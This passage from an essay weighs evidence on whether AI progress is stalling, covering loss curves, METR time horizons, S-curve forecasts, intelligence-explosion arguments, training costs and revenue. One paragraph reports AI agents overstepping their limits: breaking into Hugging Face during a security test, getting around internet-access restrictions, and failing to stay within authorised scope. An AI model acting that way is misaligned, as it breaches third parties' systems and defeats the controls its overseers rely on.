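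Such a fall can also happen without a larger training run. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations each, in many cases far fewer. Kaplan wrote that better algorithms had become the main source of growth in capability. This complicates the verdict on scaling, because critics who had predicted only that larger runs would stop producing worthwhile gains could attribute much of the progress to better methods. McCandlish did not compare these models with earlier ones, though, so Anthropic's runs may also have grown. Kaplan still considers computation perhaps the most important resource, since researchers need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

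A commenter in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, questions whether automation is needed to explain Anthropic's faster gains in capability. OpenAI's capability scores started rising about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's sped up similarly only in late 2025. If AI assistance caused Anthropic's speedup, OpenAI's similar one would still need explaining, because coding agents were then too weak to help much. The commenter suspects that both companies got the same one-time boost from large-scale reinforcement learning, but Anthropic got it later.

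Capability gains have not accelerated as much as the fall in loss. METR found no acceleration of similar size in the ECI, according to 凤凰网. On Anthropic's index, OpenAI gained 22 points in the 11 months between GPT-4o and o3, or about 24 a year, while its loss was flat. In the 19 months from o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra, it gained 27 points, or about 17 a year, although its loss fell by 0.141. A point on the index may not represent the same amount of progress at every level, but these figures don't support the idea that a given fall in loss always brings the same gain in capability. Faisal quotes Kaplan's summary that loss tends to give a lower bound on a model's capabilities but not an upper bound.

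Pachocki nevertheless expects more "transformative capabilities" when losses reach 0.68 to 0.70. If OpenAI kept to METR's later rate, it would reach that range between two and a half and four months after the 0.732 model. He gives a precise loss range but says he doesn't know what the capabilities will be, so almost any impressive result could count as fulfilling his prediction.

Deliberate delays may also make future loss curves harder to interpret. On 30 November Anthropic said it would delay pretraining its next leading model by at least six weeks to work on safety. If companies adopt limits of the kind Pachocki proposed, loss may level off because they chose to wait, and another plateau would then be poor evidence that pretraining had reached a wall.

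## GPT-5, task lengths and the argument that growth curves flatten

In the summer of 2025 AI labs still kept their loss curves secret, so outsiders had to judge progress by testing the models or using them. Many concluded that reasoning models were already nearing the limit of how much they could improve. In June, researchers at Apple reported what looked like a limit on the problems such models could solve. In August OpenAI released GPT-5, which disappointed people who had expected another leap like the one to GPT-4.

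### Apple's puzzles

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) used four puzzles whose size they could set exactly to test how well reasoning models perform as a problem gets larger. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too.

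"The Illusion of Thinking" compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its reasoning switched on and off, and DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 with the non-reasoning V3. Each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size and could write up to 64,000 tokens. The non-reasoning models did as well or better on small puzzles, with fewer tokens, but reasoning helped on medium ones. Beyond a certain size, both kinds scored close to zero. In the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks, which take 127 and 255 moves. Near that point they started to write less, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the algorithm for the solution made no real difference.

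Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied within days, and credited Claude Opus with most of the writing. The reply makes two main objections:

- Listing the moves takes about ten tokens each, so 64,000 tokens are enough for only 12 or 13 disks. Some models had written that they were stopping to avoid making the answer too long.
- River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three people. Shojaee and colleagues had included such cases and marked the models wrong for failing them.

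Lawsen then asked several models for a program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, and they nearly always wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens. There were few trials, as Lawsen admitted, and the program is a textbook exercise that a model could have memorised. Lawsen also conceded that most models collapsed well before they reached the token limit.

In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the largest Hanoi puzzles and the impossible River Crossing puzzles but kept their conclusion. They pointed out that on the eight-disk Hanoi puzzle, which takes 255 moves, the models typically made their first wrong move after about 40. The models also failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves.

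*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal et al., 2025), an independent study, then repeated two of the puzzles with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model had to give only a few moves at a time, so that the length of the answer could not be the obstacle. It still failed at Tower of Hanoi with around eight disks. In River Crossing, the size of the puzzle mattered less than how few correct routes it had. Gemini reliably solved it with 100 pairs and a boat for four, but had much more trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three.

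The sudden collapse on the Tower of Hanoi is partly arithmetic, because each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. A model that got 1% of its moves wrong would solve seven disks 28% of the time, eight disks 8% of the time and nine disks less than 1% of the time, even though it chose each move equally well. The early failures in River Crossing need another explanation, and Shojaee and colleagues suggested that examples of it were rare in the training data.

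The models of early 2025 were therefore weak at carrying out long routines by hand, even when they could write the routine as a program. That weakness is thin support for the paper's broader suggestion that current approaches "may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning". Shojaee and colleagues acknowledged that their puzzles covered a narrow slice of reasoning, and they did not forecast how later models would do.

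### Why GPT-5 looked like a plateau

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Altman had promoted it by saying that using it was like talking to an expert with a PhD. The Decoder's *GPT-5 is here and Gary Marcus is not impressed* contrasts this claim with Marcus's verdict, "the latest incremental advance". In *GPT-5*, Marcus (2025) also called the release overdue, overhyped and underwhelming.

Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, reached a wider audience with his New Yorker article *What if A.I. Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?* (2025). The magazine described GPT-5 as the latest product to suggest that progress on large language models had stalled. Newport wrote that the views of critics like Marcus seemed "increasingly moderate", in a passage reproduced by onfocus (2025). He later told NPR that people had been promised a transformative technology ever since GPT-4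 and that "GPT-5 just wasn't that", according to Georgetown University's *Professor Cal Newport Featured on NPR's All Things Considered*.

GPT-5's design encouraged this reading. It included a router that selects which of several models answers a question and how much effort it uses. The University of Edinburgh's *GPT 5 has AI just plateaued* suggested that GPT-5's new "deeper reasoning" model might only be a way of running existing models repeatedly. The sceptics were also right that pretraining had slowed, as OpenAI's loss curve later showed.

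The Epoch Capabilities Index also gives them some support. It estimates the ability of each model and the difficulty of each benchmark together, so harder benchmarks can replace the old ones once models master them. OpenAI's o3 scored 147 in April 2025, and GPT-5 scored 150 less than four months later. That is a rate of about ten points a year, compared with a trend of about 15, though rounding makes such a small difference uncertain. GPT-5 was 24 points above GPT-4, but OpenAI had released o1 and o3 in between, so users had already seen most of that gain.

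The slower pace did not last. OpenAI's best score rose another 17 points in the 13 months after GPT-5, reaching 167 with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Programmers noticed the change sooner. In January 2026 Willison wrote that GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 had crossed an "invisible capability line" and could now solve many much harder coding problems.

### How METR measures task length

METR's measure showed no slowdown at GPT-5 at all. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe how it works. METR has 228 tasks, mostly in software, each with a program that scores the result. It usually has about four software engineers attempt a task, and takes an average of the times of those who succeed. For 29% of the tasks it had no usable measurements and relied on an expert's value instead. Each AI then attempts the tasks several times on its own, and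 METR fits a curve to its successes and failures:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha - \beta\log_2 t$$

Here t is the time a person needs to do the task, p is the AI's chance of success, α reflects the AI's ability, and β is how quickly success becomes less likely as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is the value of t at which p is one half, and it equals 2^(α/β).

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives the first four values below. The last two appear in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026).

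| Model | Date | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 (tested) | at least 16 hours |

The time horizon grew 3.6-fold in the 164 days between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-5, doubling every 89 days. That matches METR's estimate for the whole period since 2024, so by this measure GPT-5, which critics took as evidence of a stall, was on trend.

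The January values are slightly too high for recent models. In March 2026 METR published a correction that lowered them by up to 20%. At a doubling time of 89 days, a 20% reduction sets the curve back by about a month. The last row of the table is less certain, because METR considers any value above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. The longest tasks take people about 30 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian expect that adding longer ones will be difficult. METR's chart ends with Mythos in May 2026, so it has no point for GPT-6 Astra.

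Nguyen and Fithian also found that equal steps on the chart do not always represent equal progress. Tasks that take people between two and 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI, so a slight improvement can raise an AI's horizon from three minutes to 30, while the next tenfold step, to five hours, requires a much larger improvement. The chart therefore exaggerates some of the growth between GPT-4 and the first reasoning models. The steps after Claude 3.7 Sonnet aren't affected, because they are all above 30 minutes. When Nguyen and Fithian plotted each AI's estimated ability directly, without converting it to minutes, the result was almost identical to METR's chart.

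The measure may not apply to other kinds of work. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's own finding that the time a task takes people was a poor predictor of AI success on questions about videos, and a later study that found the same for a broad range of economically useful tasks. A 16-hour horizon in software therefore does not mean that an AI can do half of all tasks that take a person two working days.

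### Success half the time

Few employers would keep somebody who failed at half of their assignments, so critics object that the 50% horizon makes AI look more useful than it is. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon for 80% success was only a quarter of its 50% horizon. With that ratio, METR's curve takes a simple form:

$$S(t) = \frac{h}{h+t}$$

S(t) is the chance of success on a task of length t, and h is the 50% horizon. If the same curve applied, a model with a 16-hour horizon would succeed 80% of the time on four-hour tasks, but 99% of the time only on tasks of about ten minutes. As with Ord's estimates, the ten-minute figure is very uncertain.

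This objection affects the curve's level more than its direction. If the ratio between the two horizons stays the same, the 80% horizon grows as fast as the 50% horizon and trails it by two doublings. At a doubling time of four months, close to several 2026 estimates, it trails by eight months. The UK's AI Security Institute, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), found that METR's 80% horizon doubled every 4.2 months.

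Reliability matters less when results are easy to check, because a user can throw away a bad one and try again, although an AI that fails a task once usually fails it every time. METR also times only the people who succeed, so the human workers in its comparison sometimes fail too.

### The S-curve argument

A common reply to charts like METR's is that no exponential lasts forever. Growth that looks exponential often turns out to be the start of an S-curve, which flattens towards a ceiling. The simplest S-curve is the logistic, on which a quantity x grows at the proportional rate

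$$\frac{1}{x}\frac{dx}{dt} = r\left(1-\frac{x}{K}\right)$$

K is the ceiling and r is the growth rate at the start, when x is tiny. When x reaches a tenth of the ceiling, the growth rate has fallen by only a tenth. The table shows what follows if x doubles every four months at first.

| Share of the ceiling | Doubling time at the current rate | Time since x was at a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.4 months | |
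| 25% | 5.3 months | 6 months |
| 50% | 8 months | 13 months |
| 75% | 16 months | 19 months |
| 90% | 40 months | 25 months |

METR's data are too noisy to distinguish a doubling time of 4 months from one of 4.4. The step from GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.5 implies a doubling time of about six months, and the next step, to Opus 4.6, implies about two. If the ceiling were 160 hours, roughly a month of full-time work, a model with a 16-hour horizon would be at a tenth of it and the chart would still look exponential, but the curve would be nearly flat within about two years. The data are therefore compatible with a ceiling not far above today's models, but they give no reason to expect one.

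Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-curve to METR's results for 15 leading models, up to November 2025. They estimated that its inflection point, where growth stops accelerating, was 6 June 2025. METR had also tried an S-curve, but found that the inflection point was far in the future.

The two fits differ partly because they weight errors differently. METR fits a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon, so a 50% error counts about equally for a weak model and a strong one. Ge and colleagues minimised errors in the horizon itself, so the few strongest models have most of the influence on the fit. By their measure, the S-curve fitted far better than METR's exponential, with a mean squared error of 27 compared with 340, but they noted that this was not a fair comparison.

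They also proposed an explanation, a second model in which capability is the quality of the base model multiplied by a boost from reasoning, and each follows its own S-curve. They proved that a product of S-curves that start at different times can look exponential until the last one flattens. On this account, base models levelled off in late 2024 and reasoning kept the growth going, so progress would stop unless someone found another source of gains. That fits the plateau in OpenAI's pretraining losses. But those losses began falling again in 2026, so a component that seems to have levelled off may not have reached its ceiling.

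The estimate that growth reached its inflection point in June 2025 soon proved wrong. A logistic curve levels off at twice its height at the inflection point. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, two months after the estimated inflection, so the fit implied a ceiling no higher than about twice GPT-5's time horizon, or seven hours on METR's January figures. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026, the month Ge and colleagues published.

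In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, Alexander (2026) gave Ge and colleagues' paper first place in a mock hall of fame for people who see an S-curve, or sigmoid, too early. Second place went to forecasters who predicted year after year that the growth of solar power would level off, while it continued at the same rate. Third were United Nations projections that falling birth rates were about to stabilise. Alexander accepted that every exponential ends, but argued that this does not help predict when. His ridicule is a little unfair to Ge and colleagues, who wrote that continued exponential growth was plausible and that they wanted to show how fragile forecasts of it were. But they did claim that the inflection point had passed.

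Alexander thinks the best way to predict when a trend will end is to understand what drives it. For example, an epidemic slows when it runs out of people to infect, and engineers could have worked out the top speed of a ramjet. Since nobody understands AI progress that well, he falls back on Lindy's law, which he also used to estimate how long a new AI design would take to arrive.

A commenter in the Hacker News thread *The sigmoids won't save you* doubted that the law applies to trends at all. The doubt is reasonable, because the law's forecast depends on which start date is used. METR's series starts with GPT-2 in 2019, which gives an even chance that the trend ends within about seven years and a 25% chance that it ends within two and a half. But the faster growth dates only from 2024. Counting from then, there is an even chance that it ends in less than two and a half years and a 25% chance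 that it ends within ten months.

A commenter in a duplicate Hacker News thread argued that technologies advance through successive S-curves, each requiring a discovery nobody can predict. Ge and colleagues' model is similar, and so is Alexander's own example of the airspeed record. Jets replaced propellers, and the record then stopped at about 3,500 km/h because nobody wanted to pay for the next step. Alexander and his critics disagree mainly about whether discoveries in AI will keep coming, and the shape of the past curve can't settle that.

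### Self-improvement and diminishing returns

Alexander's advice to study the process behind the trend applies especially to AI systems that help build their successors. Many people in the industry expect such systems to cause an intelligence explosion, in which each generation of AI develops a better one faster than the last. Ramez Naam, a technology writer known for predicting early that solar power would become cheap, argued in September that the feedback is too weak to cause one (*Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam 2026).

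He estimates that the feedback would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. A simplified loop shows what this means. Suppose an improvement of size 1 enables AI to add a further improvement of size f, which leads to another of size f², and so on. If f is below 1, the total is

$$1 + f + f^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-f}$$

If f is 1 or more, the total has no limit. A loop that needs to be five to ten times stronger to reach an f of 1 has an f between 0.1 and 0.2, so self-improvement would add only 11 to 25% to the original gain.

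Naam's reason is that ideas get harder to find. On his account, developers need exponentially more resources to keep up the same pace, so much of the extra research that AI performs may go into preventing a slowdown. He also saw no sign of runaway acceleration in the measurements available to him. He still expects very rapid progress by the standards of almost any other technology, not a stall. He admits he could be wrong, because forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

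Noah Smith, the economics blogger who published the essay, was agnostic because the argument rests on many assumptions. He also questioned how much the answer matters in practice, since he expects the AI of 2040 to "look godlike" with or without an explosion. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, a mathematical analysis published by Forethought, supports Naam on the most extreme scenario, in which growth becomes infinite in a finite time. This can happen only if the time needed to produce each new generation shrinks rapidly towards zero. But growth can be faster than exponential without ever becoming infinite, so ruling out that scenario doesn't rule out acceleration.

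A more basic problem is that f may change. Naam's estimate describes a period when people still led most of the research. If AI took over enough of it to raise f from 0.2 to 0.5, self-improvement would double the original gain instead of adding a quarter to it. OpenAI's loss began to fall much faster in 2026, but the company attributed only a smaller part of the speedup to automation.

### Why a measured curve might go flat

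If one of these charts levels off, the cause could be the limits of the test. Any score with a maximum of 100% must eventually flatten, even if the models keep improving. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (Amin, 2026) gives an example from March 2026, when the five best models on SWE-bench, a test of fixing bugs in real software, were within 1.3 points of each other, but their scores on a set of graduate-level science questions ranged over 9.1 points. METR's horizon has no fixed maximum, but in practice the length of its tasks limits what it can measure. Nguyen and Fithian warn that if METR adds longer tasks, they may not get harder for AI at the same rate as the existing ones, so the curve could bend even if the pace of progress stayed the same.

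Developers can also hold models back. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a security test in July 2026, OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). In late September it paused training of its most capable models after an agent got around restrictions on internet access, the Press Trust of India reported. Reuters reported the same month that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. Anthropic also paused some of its riskier training for several weeks that summer.

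These interruptions were too short to explain a long plateau. If Epoch's index rises 15 points a year, a two-week delay lowers it by about half a point, and the six-week delay that Anthropic announced in November would lower it by less than two. A six-week delay would lower a task horizon that doubles every four months by about a fifth, which is no more than METR's correction in March. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, within weeks of the date it had planned for GPT-6.1. A year-long pause, however, would look just like a stall on a chart of released models.

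To show that capability itself had stalled, researchers would need a test that models were far from mastering. They would also need results for unreleased models, dated by when their training ended, and confirmation that developers were still training at full scale.

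## The cost of further scaling and its economic return

Developers can train at full scale only while somebody pays for it. Some critics have long expected scaling to become too expensive to continue, and two early versions of this argument included explicit calculations.

### Two early calculations

Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2020), in *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*, studied how error rates had fallen as researchers used more computation. On ImageNet, a test of recognising objects in photographs, the best system then had an error rate of 11.5%. Even on the more optimistic of their two extrapolations, reaching 5% would take about 100,000 times as much computation and cost around $100 billion. In a 2021 magazine article they gave a less steep rule, in which computation rises with the ninth power of the improvement. Under that rule, halving the error rate takes about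 500 times as much computation (2⁹ is 512), and going from 11.5% to 5% takes about 1,800 times as much. A modest change in the exponent therefore changes the computation required more than fiftyfold.

Nobody spent $100 billion on ImageNet. The best systems had reached an error rate of about 9% by 2022, and much of the field had moved on to models that handle many tasks. The 5% target was also poor. Northcutt and colleagues estimated in 2021 that at least 6% of the labels in ImageNet's validation set were wrong, so even a perfect system would have had a measured error rate above 5%.

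Thompson and colleagues' warning assumed that a given gain in accuracy would keep requiring as much computation as before, and that assumption failed. *Algorithmic Progress in Computer Vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) found that better algorithms halved the computation needed for a given ImageNet score about every nine months, which amounts to a reduction by a factor of about 100 over five years. Thompson and colleagues had said that more efficient methods were the solution, so their warning applied only if the field failed to develop them.

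*AI and Compute* (Lohn and Musser, 2022), a report for a Georgetown University think tank, projected training costs from the growth between 2012 and 2018, when the computation used in the largest training runs doubled every 3.4 months. Had that trend continued, the largest model at the end of 2021 would have cost about $450 million to train at cloud prices. The US economy produced about $23 trillion that year, or 51,000 times as much. Closing that gap would take 15.6 doublings, or 53 months, so by 2026 training one model would have cost more than the country's annual output.

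Lohn and Musser offered this as proof that the trend had to break, and growth in computation did slow. The old trend, a doubling every 3.4 months, is growth of 11.5 times a year, while Epoch AI later estimated the actual rate at about four times a year. Over five years, the old trend would have multiplied computation by about 200,000, while the actual rate multiplies it by about 1,000. The slower growth was still enough for GPT-4 and its successors.

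### What Epoch AI thought possible by 2030

Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates how large a training run each of four physical limits would allow. The table compares the central estimates, which have wide ranges, with the roughly 2 × 10²⁵ operations used to train GPT-4.

| Limit | Largest run by 2030 (operations) | Multiple of GPT-4 |
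|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 2 × 10²⁹ | 10,000 |
| Chips | 9 × 10²⁹ | 45,000 |
| Data | 2 × 10³⁰ | 100,000 |
| Latency | 3 × 10³¹ | 1.5 million |

Latency is the time signals take to pass through a model's layers and between chips. A training run consists of many steps that must happen in order, so beyond some point adding chips doesn't make it finish sooner.

Electricity was the tightest limit, and it still left room for growth of about four times a year until 2030. Epoch estimated that a run on that trend would draw about 6 gigawatts. Mint's *The AI World Order, and India's place in it* puts the capacity of all AI data centres at 29.6 gigawatts, so the run would need about a fifth of existing capacity, though no single site has close to 6 gigawatts. Running at 6 gigawatts for a whole year would use about 53 terawatt-hours. The International Energy Agency expects data centres to use roughly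 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, about twice as much as in 2025, according to Entrepreneur Middle East's *State of AI 2026 Report* (2026), which summarises a consultancy's report. The run would use under 6% of the 2030 total.

Local politics may be a tighter limit than the power supply. In November 2026, US voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, according to *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* (Constantin, 2026).

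Investment and chip supply have kept pace with scaling so far. Epoch thought that a training run of this size would require hundreds of billions of dollars of investment. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta are projected to spend more than $720 billion on buildings and equipment in 2026, nearly five times what they spent in 2023, although much of that will go to serving customers rather than training models. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) estimates that the world's supply of AI computing has grown a thousandfold since the start of 2022, or nearly fivefold a year.

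Part of that growth can happen only once. Before ChatGPT, manufacturers were already making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, and chip factories could switch to AI designs fairly easily. Once AI uses most of the suitable capacity, further growth will depend on building new factories. Second Thoughts expects some of these advantages to run out, but they still drive growth.

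Actual training runs may be well below what the limits allow. If training computation grew fourfold each year from GPT-4, a run would use about 2.6 × 10²⁷ operations by autumn 2026. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year used fewer than 10²⁶. Anthropic is only one company, however, and developers can also use computation for experiments and for serving customers. According to Stanford HAI's annual *AI Index Report 2026*, training computation has continued to rise across the industry, while reported parameter counts have stayed near a trillion for three years. Epoch's estimate of what is possible therefore remains plausible, but it does not predict how much computation developers will choose to buy.

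### Ord's scaling paradox

The philosopher Toby Ord argued in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* that the scaling laws, which made developers so optimistic, describe remarkably bad returns. He defines accuracy, a, as 1 divided by the loss. On the 2020 curve of Kaplan and colleagues, the computation required is then

$$C = k\,a^{20}$$

where k is a constant. Raising accuracy by 10% takes 6.7 times the computation. The exponents for data and parameters are 11 and 13. Computer scientists often call a problem tractable if the resources it needs grow as a fixed power of its size, but those powers are rarely above 3.

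The returns to scaling can look even worse when measured by exam scores. Ord likens the returns in OpenAI's charts for o1 to those of brute force, which tries every possible answer. He also notes that GPT-3 and GPT-4 each used about 70 times as much computation as the model before, an increase in resources that people in most fields would expect to bring a visible improvement.

Progress over time still looked fast because the inputs grew exponentially too. Ord multiplies fourfold yearly growth in computation by a threefold yearly saving from better algorithms, for a combined twelvefold gain each year. On Kaplan's curve, that raises accuracy by 13% a year and halves the loss in 5.6 years. Halving it would take ten years with more computation alone, or 12.6 with better algorithms alone.

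Ord did not conclude that scaling was a mistake. When Sutskever and Amodei became convinced of scaling, a large company could afford a training run thousands of times larger than any before, and scaling might lead to a system that could do more than half of all human labour. If profits rise faster than technical scores, the profits from each generation of models can fund the next until power, chips or data run out. The biggest spenders would then gain most from spending more, leaving only a few competitors. Second Thoughts describes a market much like this, in which only five companies have been able to spend the billions that a leading model costs, and three of them have gained little from it.

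One disputable step in Ord's argument is his claim that better algorithms lower the cost of reaching a given loss without changing how steeply the cost rises. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) attributes most of the efficiency gains it could explain between 2012 and 2023 to the move from older networks to the transformer, whose advantage grows with scale. A change of that kind does alter the steepness. Ord allows for something similar at the end of his essay, suggesting that a design with much better returns might exist, since people become intelligent without reading the internet.

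### What reinforcement learning and longer answers cost

In October 2025 Ord extended the argument to reasoning models. From charts that OpenAI and others had published, he estimated that letting a model use 100 times as much computation per answer typically raised its score on a hard mathematics exam from 20% to 80%. Getting the same rise from training took 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. He estimated that matching a hundredfold increase in pretraining, roughly the step from one numbered GPT model to the next, would take about 1,000 times the computation per answer or a million times the reinforcement learning.

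Scaling up reinforcement learning had nevertheless been good value, because developers started with so little of it. The table shows how much each tenfold increase adds to the total cost of training if pretraining stays the same.

| Reinforcement learning, as a share of pretraining | Total training cost rises by a factor of |
|---|---|
| From 1% to 10% | 1.09 |
| From 10% to 100% | 1.8 |
| From 100% to 1,000% | 5.5 |
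| From 1,000% to 10,000% | 9.2 |

Ord thought leading developers were then approaching 100%, and perhaps one more cheap tenfold step remained. After that, much of the progress would have to come from inference scaling. A developer pays for a larger training run once, but if a model needs 30 times as many tokens per answer, the extra cost recurs with every question a customer asks.

His cost calculations follow directly from his estimates, but those estimates rest on a few curves, mostly for one kind of mathematics exam, and OpenAI had removed the numbers from the computation axis of its chart. He also assumed that growth in pretraining had stalled, which was a fair description of OpenAI when he wrote, but pretraining picked up again in 2026. The bargain he described may well have ended when he expected, with better pretraining making up for it.

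### How fast the price of a given ability falls

The usual reply to these figures is that the same ability keeps getting cheaper. According to Entrepreneur Middle East, a model at the level of GPT-3.5 cost about $20 per million tokens in November 2022 and $0.07 in October 2024. The price fell by a factor of more than 280 in 23 months, or about 19 per year.

Other estimates differ widely. In 2025 Epoch AI found that the price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the task. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) estimated a factor of 5 to 10 a year for leading models. After removing the effects of cheaper hardware and competition between sellers, they attributed a factor of about 3 a year to better algorithms, the same figure Ord used for training.

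These figures conflict partly because they measure different things. A seller can cut its price by accepting a smaller profit, and a small model can match an old one on one exam without matching it elsewhere. The largest falls also tend to come from comparisons that start just after a new ability appears, when only one expensive model has it. The threefold estimate is the most relevant to a price wall because it comes closest to measuring how much less computation the same result requires.

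New models are still expensive to train, even though access to older abilities has become cheaper. *The great Generative AI unraveling* (Marcus, 2026) called training "ridiculously expensive and getting more expensive" and, citing a post on X, said the Claude 5.5 family had reportedly cost $10 billion to develop. If the figure is right, the cost is a tiny fraction of the US economy, far below the trend that Lohn and Musser had shown to be impossible to sustain. It is also less than two months of Anthropic's revenue at the rate reached by August, though most of that revenue has to cover other costs.

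If prices and methods stayed the same, however, the next big step would take 70 times as much spending again, or $700 billion. That is nearly as much as the four largest buyers of data centres will spend on everything in 2026. Developers can avoid that cost only by taking smaller steps or continuing to find savings.

### Why adoption may be slow

A developer also needs customers who will pay for the improvement. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI will change the economy over decades, however quickly the models improve. They treat inventing methods, building useful products and adopting those products as separate stages, each with its own speed. Factories, for example, took about 40 years to benefit fully from electric motors, because owners had to redesign their buildings and reorganise the work. Where mistakes are dangerous, regulation and the need for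 evidence slow adoption further.

Record-breaking user numbers exaggerate how much generative AI has changed work. One survey found that 40% of US adults had used it by August 2024, but most used it so rarely that it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours.

The 2026 data fit parts of this view. The Decoder's *Stanford's AI Index 2026 shows rapid progress, growing safety concerns, and declining* (2026) reports that generative AI reached 53% of the population within three years, faster than the personal computer or the internet. But in nearly every business department, the share of companies using AI agents was still in single digits. The AI Index also reports productivity gains of 14 to 26% in customer support and software development, and weaker or negative effects on tasks that need more judgement.

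Benchmark scores can make models look more ready for work than they are. AI agents now fix 96% of the software bugs in SWE-bench Verified, according to Entrepreneur Middle East. METR asked maintainers of such software to review AI fixes that had passed the tests, and they would have rejected about half.

Real gains of this size can be invisible in national statistics. If AI made 5% of all workers 20% more productive over three years, total output would rise by 1%, which would be hard to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations. Labour-market effects are uneven. Infobae's *Stanford midió cinco años de inteligencia artificial* (2026) ("Stanford measured five years of artificial intelligence") describes Danish research that found no effect on earnings or hours worked. In the United States, by contrast, employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% lower in June 2026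 than it would have been if it had kept pace with employment among their peers in less exposed jobs.

Revenue is the hardest figure to reconcile with slow adoption. Anthropic's annualised revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) rose from about $1 billion in 2024 to $65 billion by August 2026. If the first figure is for the end of 2024, sales doubled in slightly under three and a half months on average, much faster than training computation has grown. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that $65 billion is small compared with the world's total wages, and that much of it may come from programmers, who can adopt a new tool without reorganising their workplace. Their theory allows for fast adoption in a few occupations. But if sales kept doubling at this pace for another two years, spending would be too large to explain that way.

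### Whether AI pays its way

In November 2026, a panel convened by Stanford University published the third report of its One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100). The 12-member panel, chaired by Michael Wooldridge of Oxford, judged that scaling had driven the main advances of the past five years but was now running into limits. Constantin explains that high-quality data is getting scarce and that computation for leading models costs too much. The panel expects the next phase to depend on better algorithms, smaller models and more time to reason.

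The report states that "AI is not yet paying its way." It finds no sign of AI's economic impact in macroeconomic data or companies' returns, while investment in data centres and chips has surpassed earlier booms. Nvidia alone accounted for more than 15% of the rise in US share prices in 2025.

The report warns about scaling but does not forecast a stall. The last of its 12 conclusions, as listed by Smith (2026) in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*, is that if the current pace continues, the next five years should surprise people as much as the past five did. The warning is consistent with this expectation of fast progress if cheaper methods replace brute-force scaling. But the panel also warned that the report would be out of date by the time anyone read it. Less than two weeks later, OpenAI published the curve showing that its pretraining loss had fallen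 unusually fast that year.

Some of the value that AI creates goes to its users rather than to the companies that build it, so it doesn't help to pay for data centres. Economists call this consumer surplus, the difference between what a product is worth to its users and what they pay for it. Stanford HAI estimates that generative AI's annual consumer surplus in the US reached $172 billion by early 2026, up from $112 billion a year earlier, mostly from tools that are free or nearly free. The 2026 figure is about 0.6% of the US economy.

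If equipment lasts five years, $720 billion of spending has to bring in about $144 billion a year just to recover its cost, before electricity, staff and interest. The next year's spending adds a similar amount. Not all of the money goes to AI, and these companies also use AI to improve advertising and other existing businesses, so no single revenue figure can show whether the investment pays off. Anthropic's $65 billion suggests that customers will pay on roughly the scale needed, but part of it goes to the cloud companies to rent their computers.

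Investors are covering much of the gap between AI developers' spending and their revenue. Entrepreneur Middle East reports that AI companies raised $226 billion in the first quarter of 2026, more than in all of 2025, and that over half of it came from one OpenAI round. The AI Index counted $285.9 billion of private AI investment in the United States alone in 2025, so whether the quarter exceeded the previous year depends on which deals are included. Developers do not yet finance their growth from sales alone, and doing so would have been the best evidence that cost is not limiting further scaling.

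### Marcus's financial warnings

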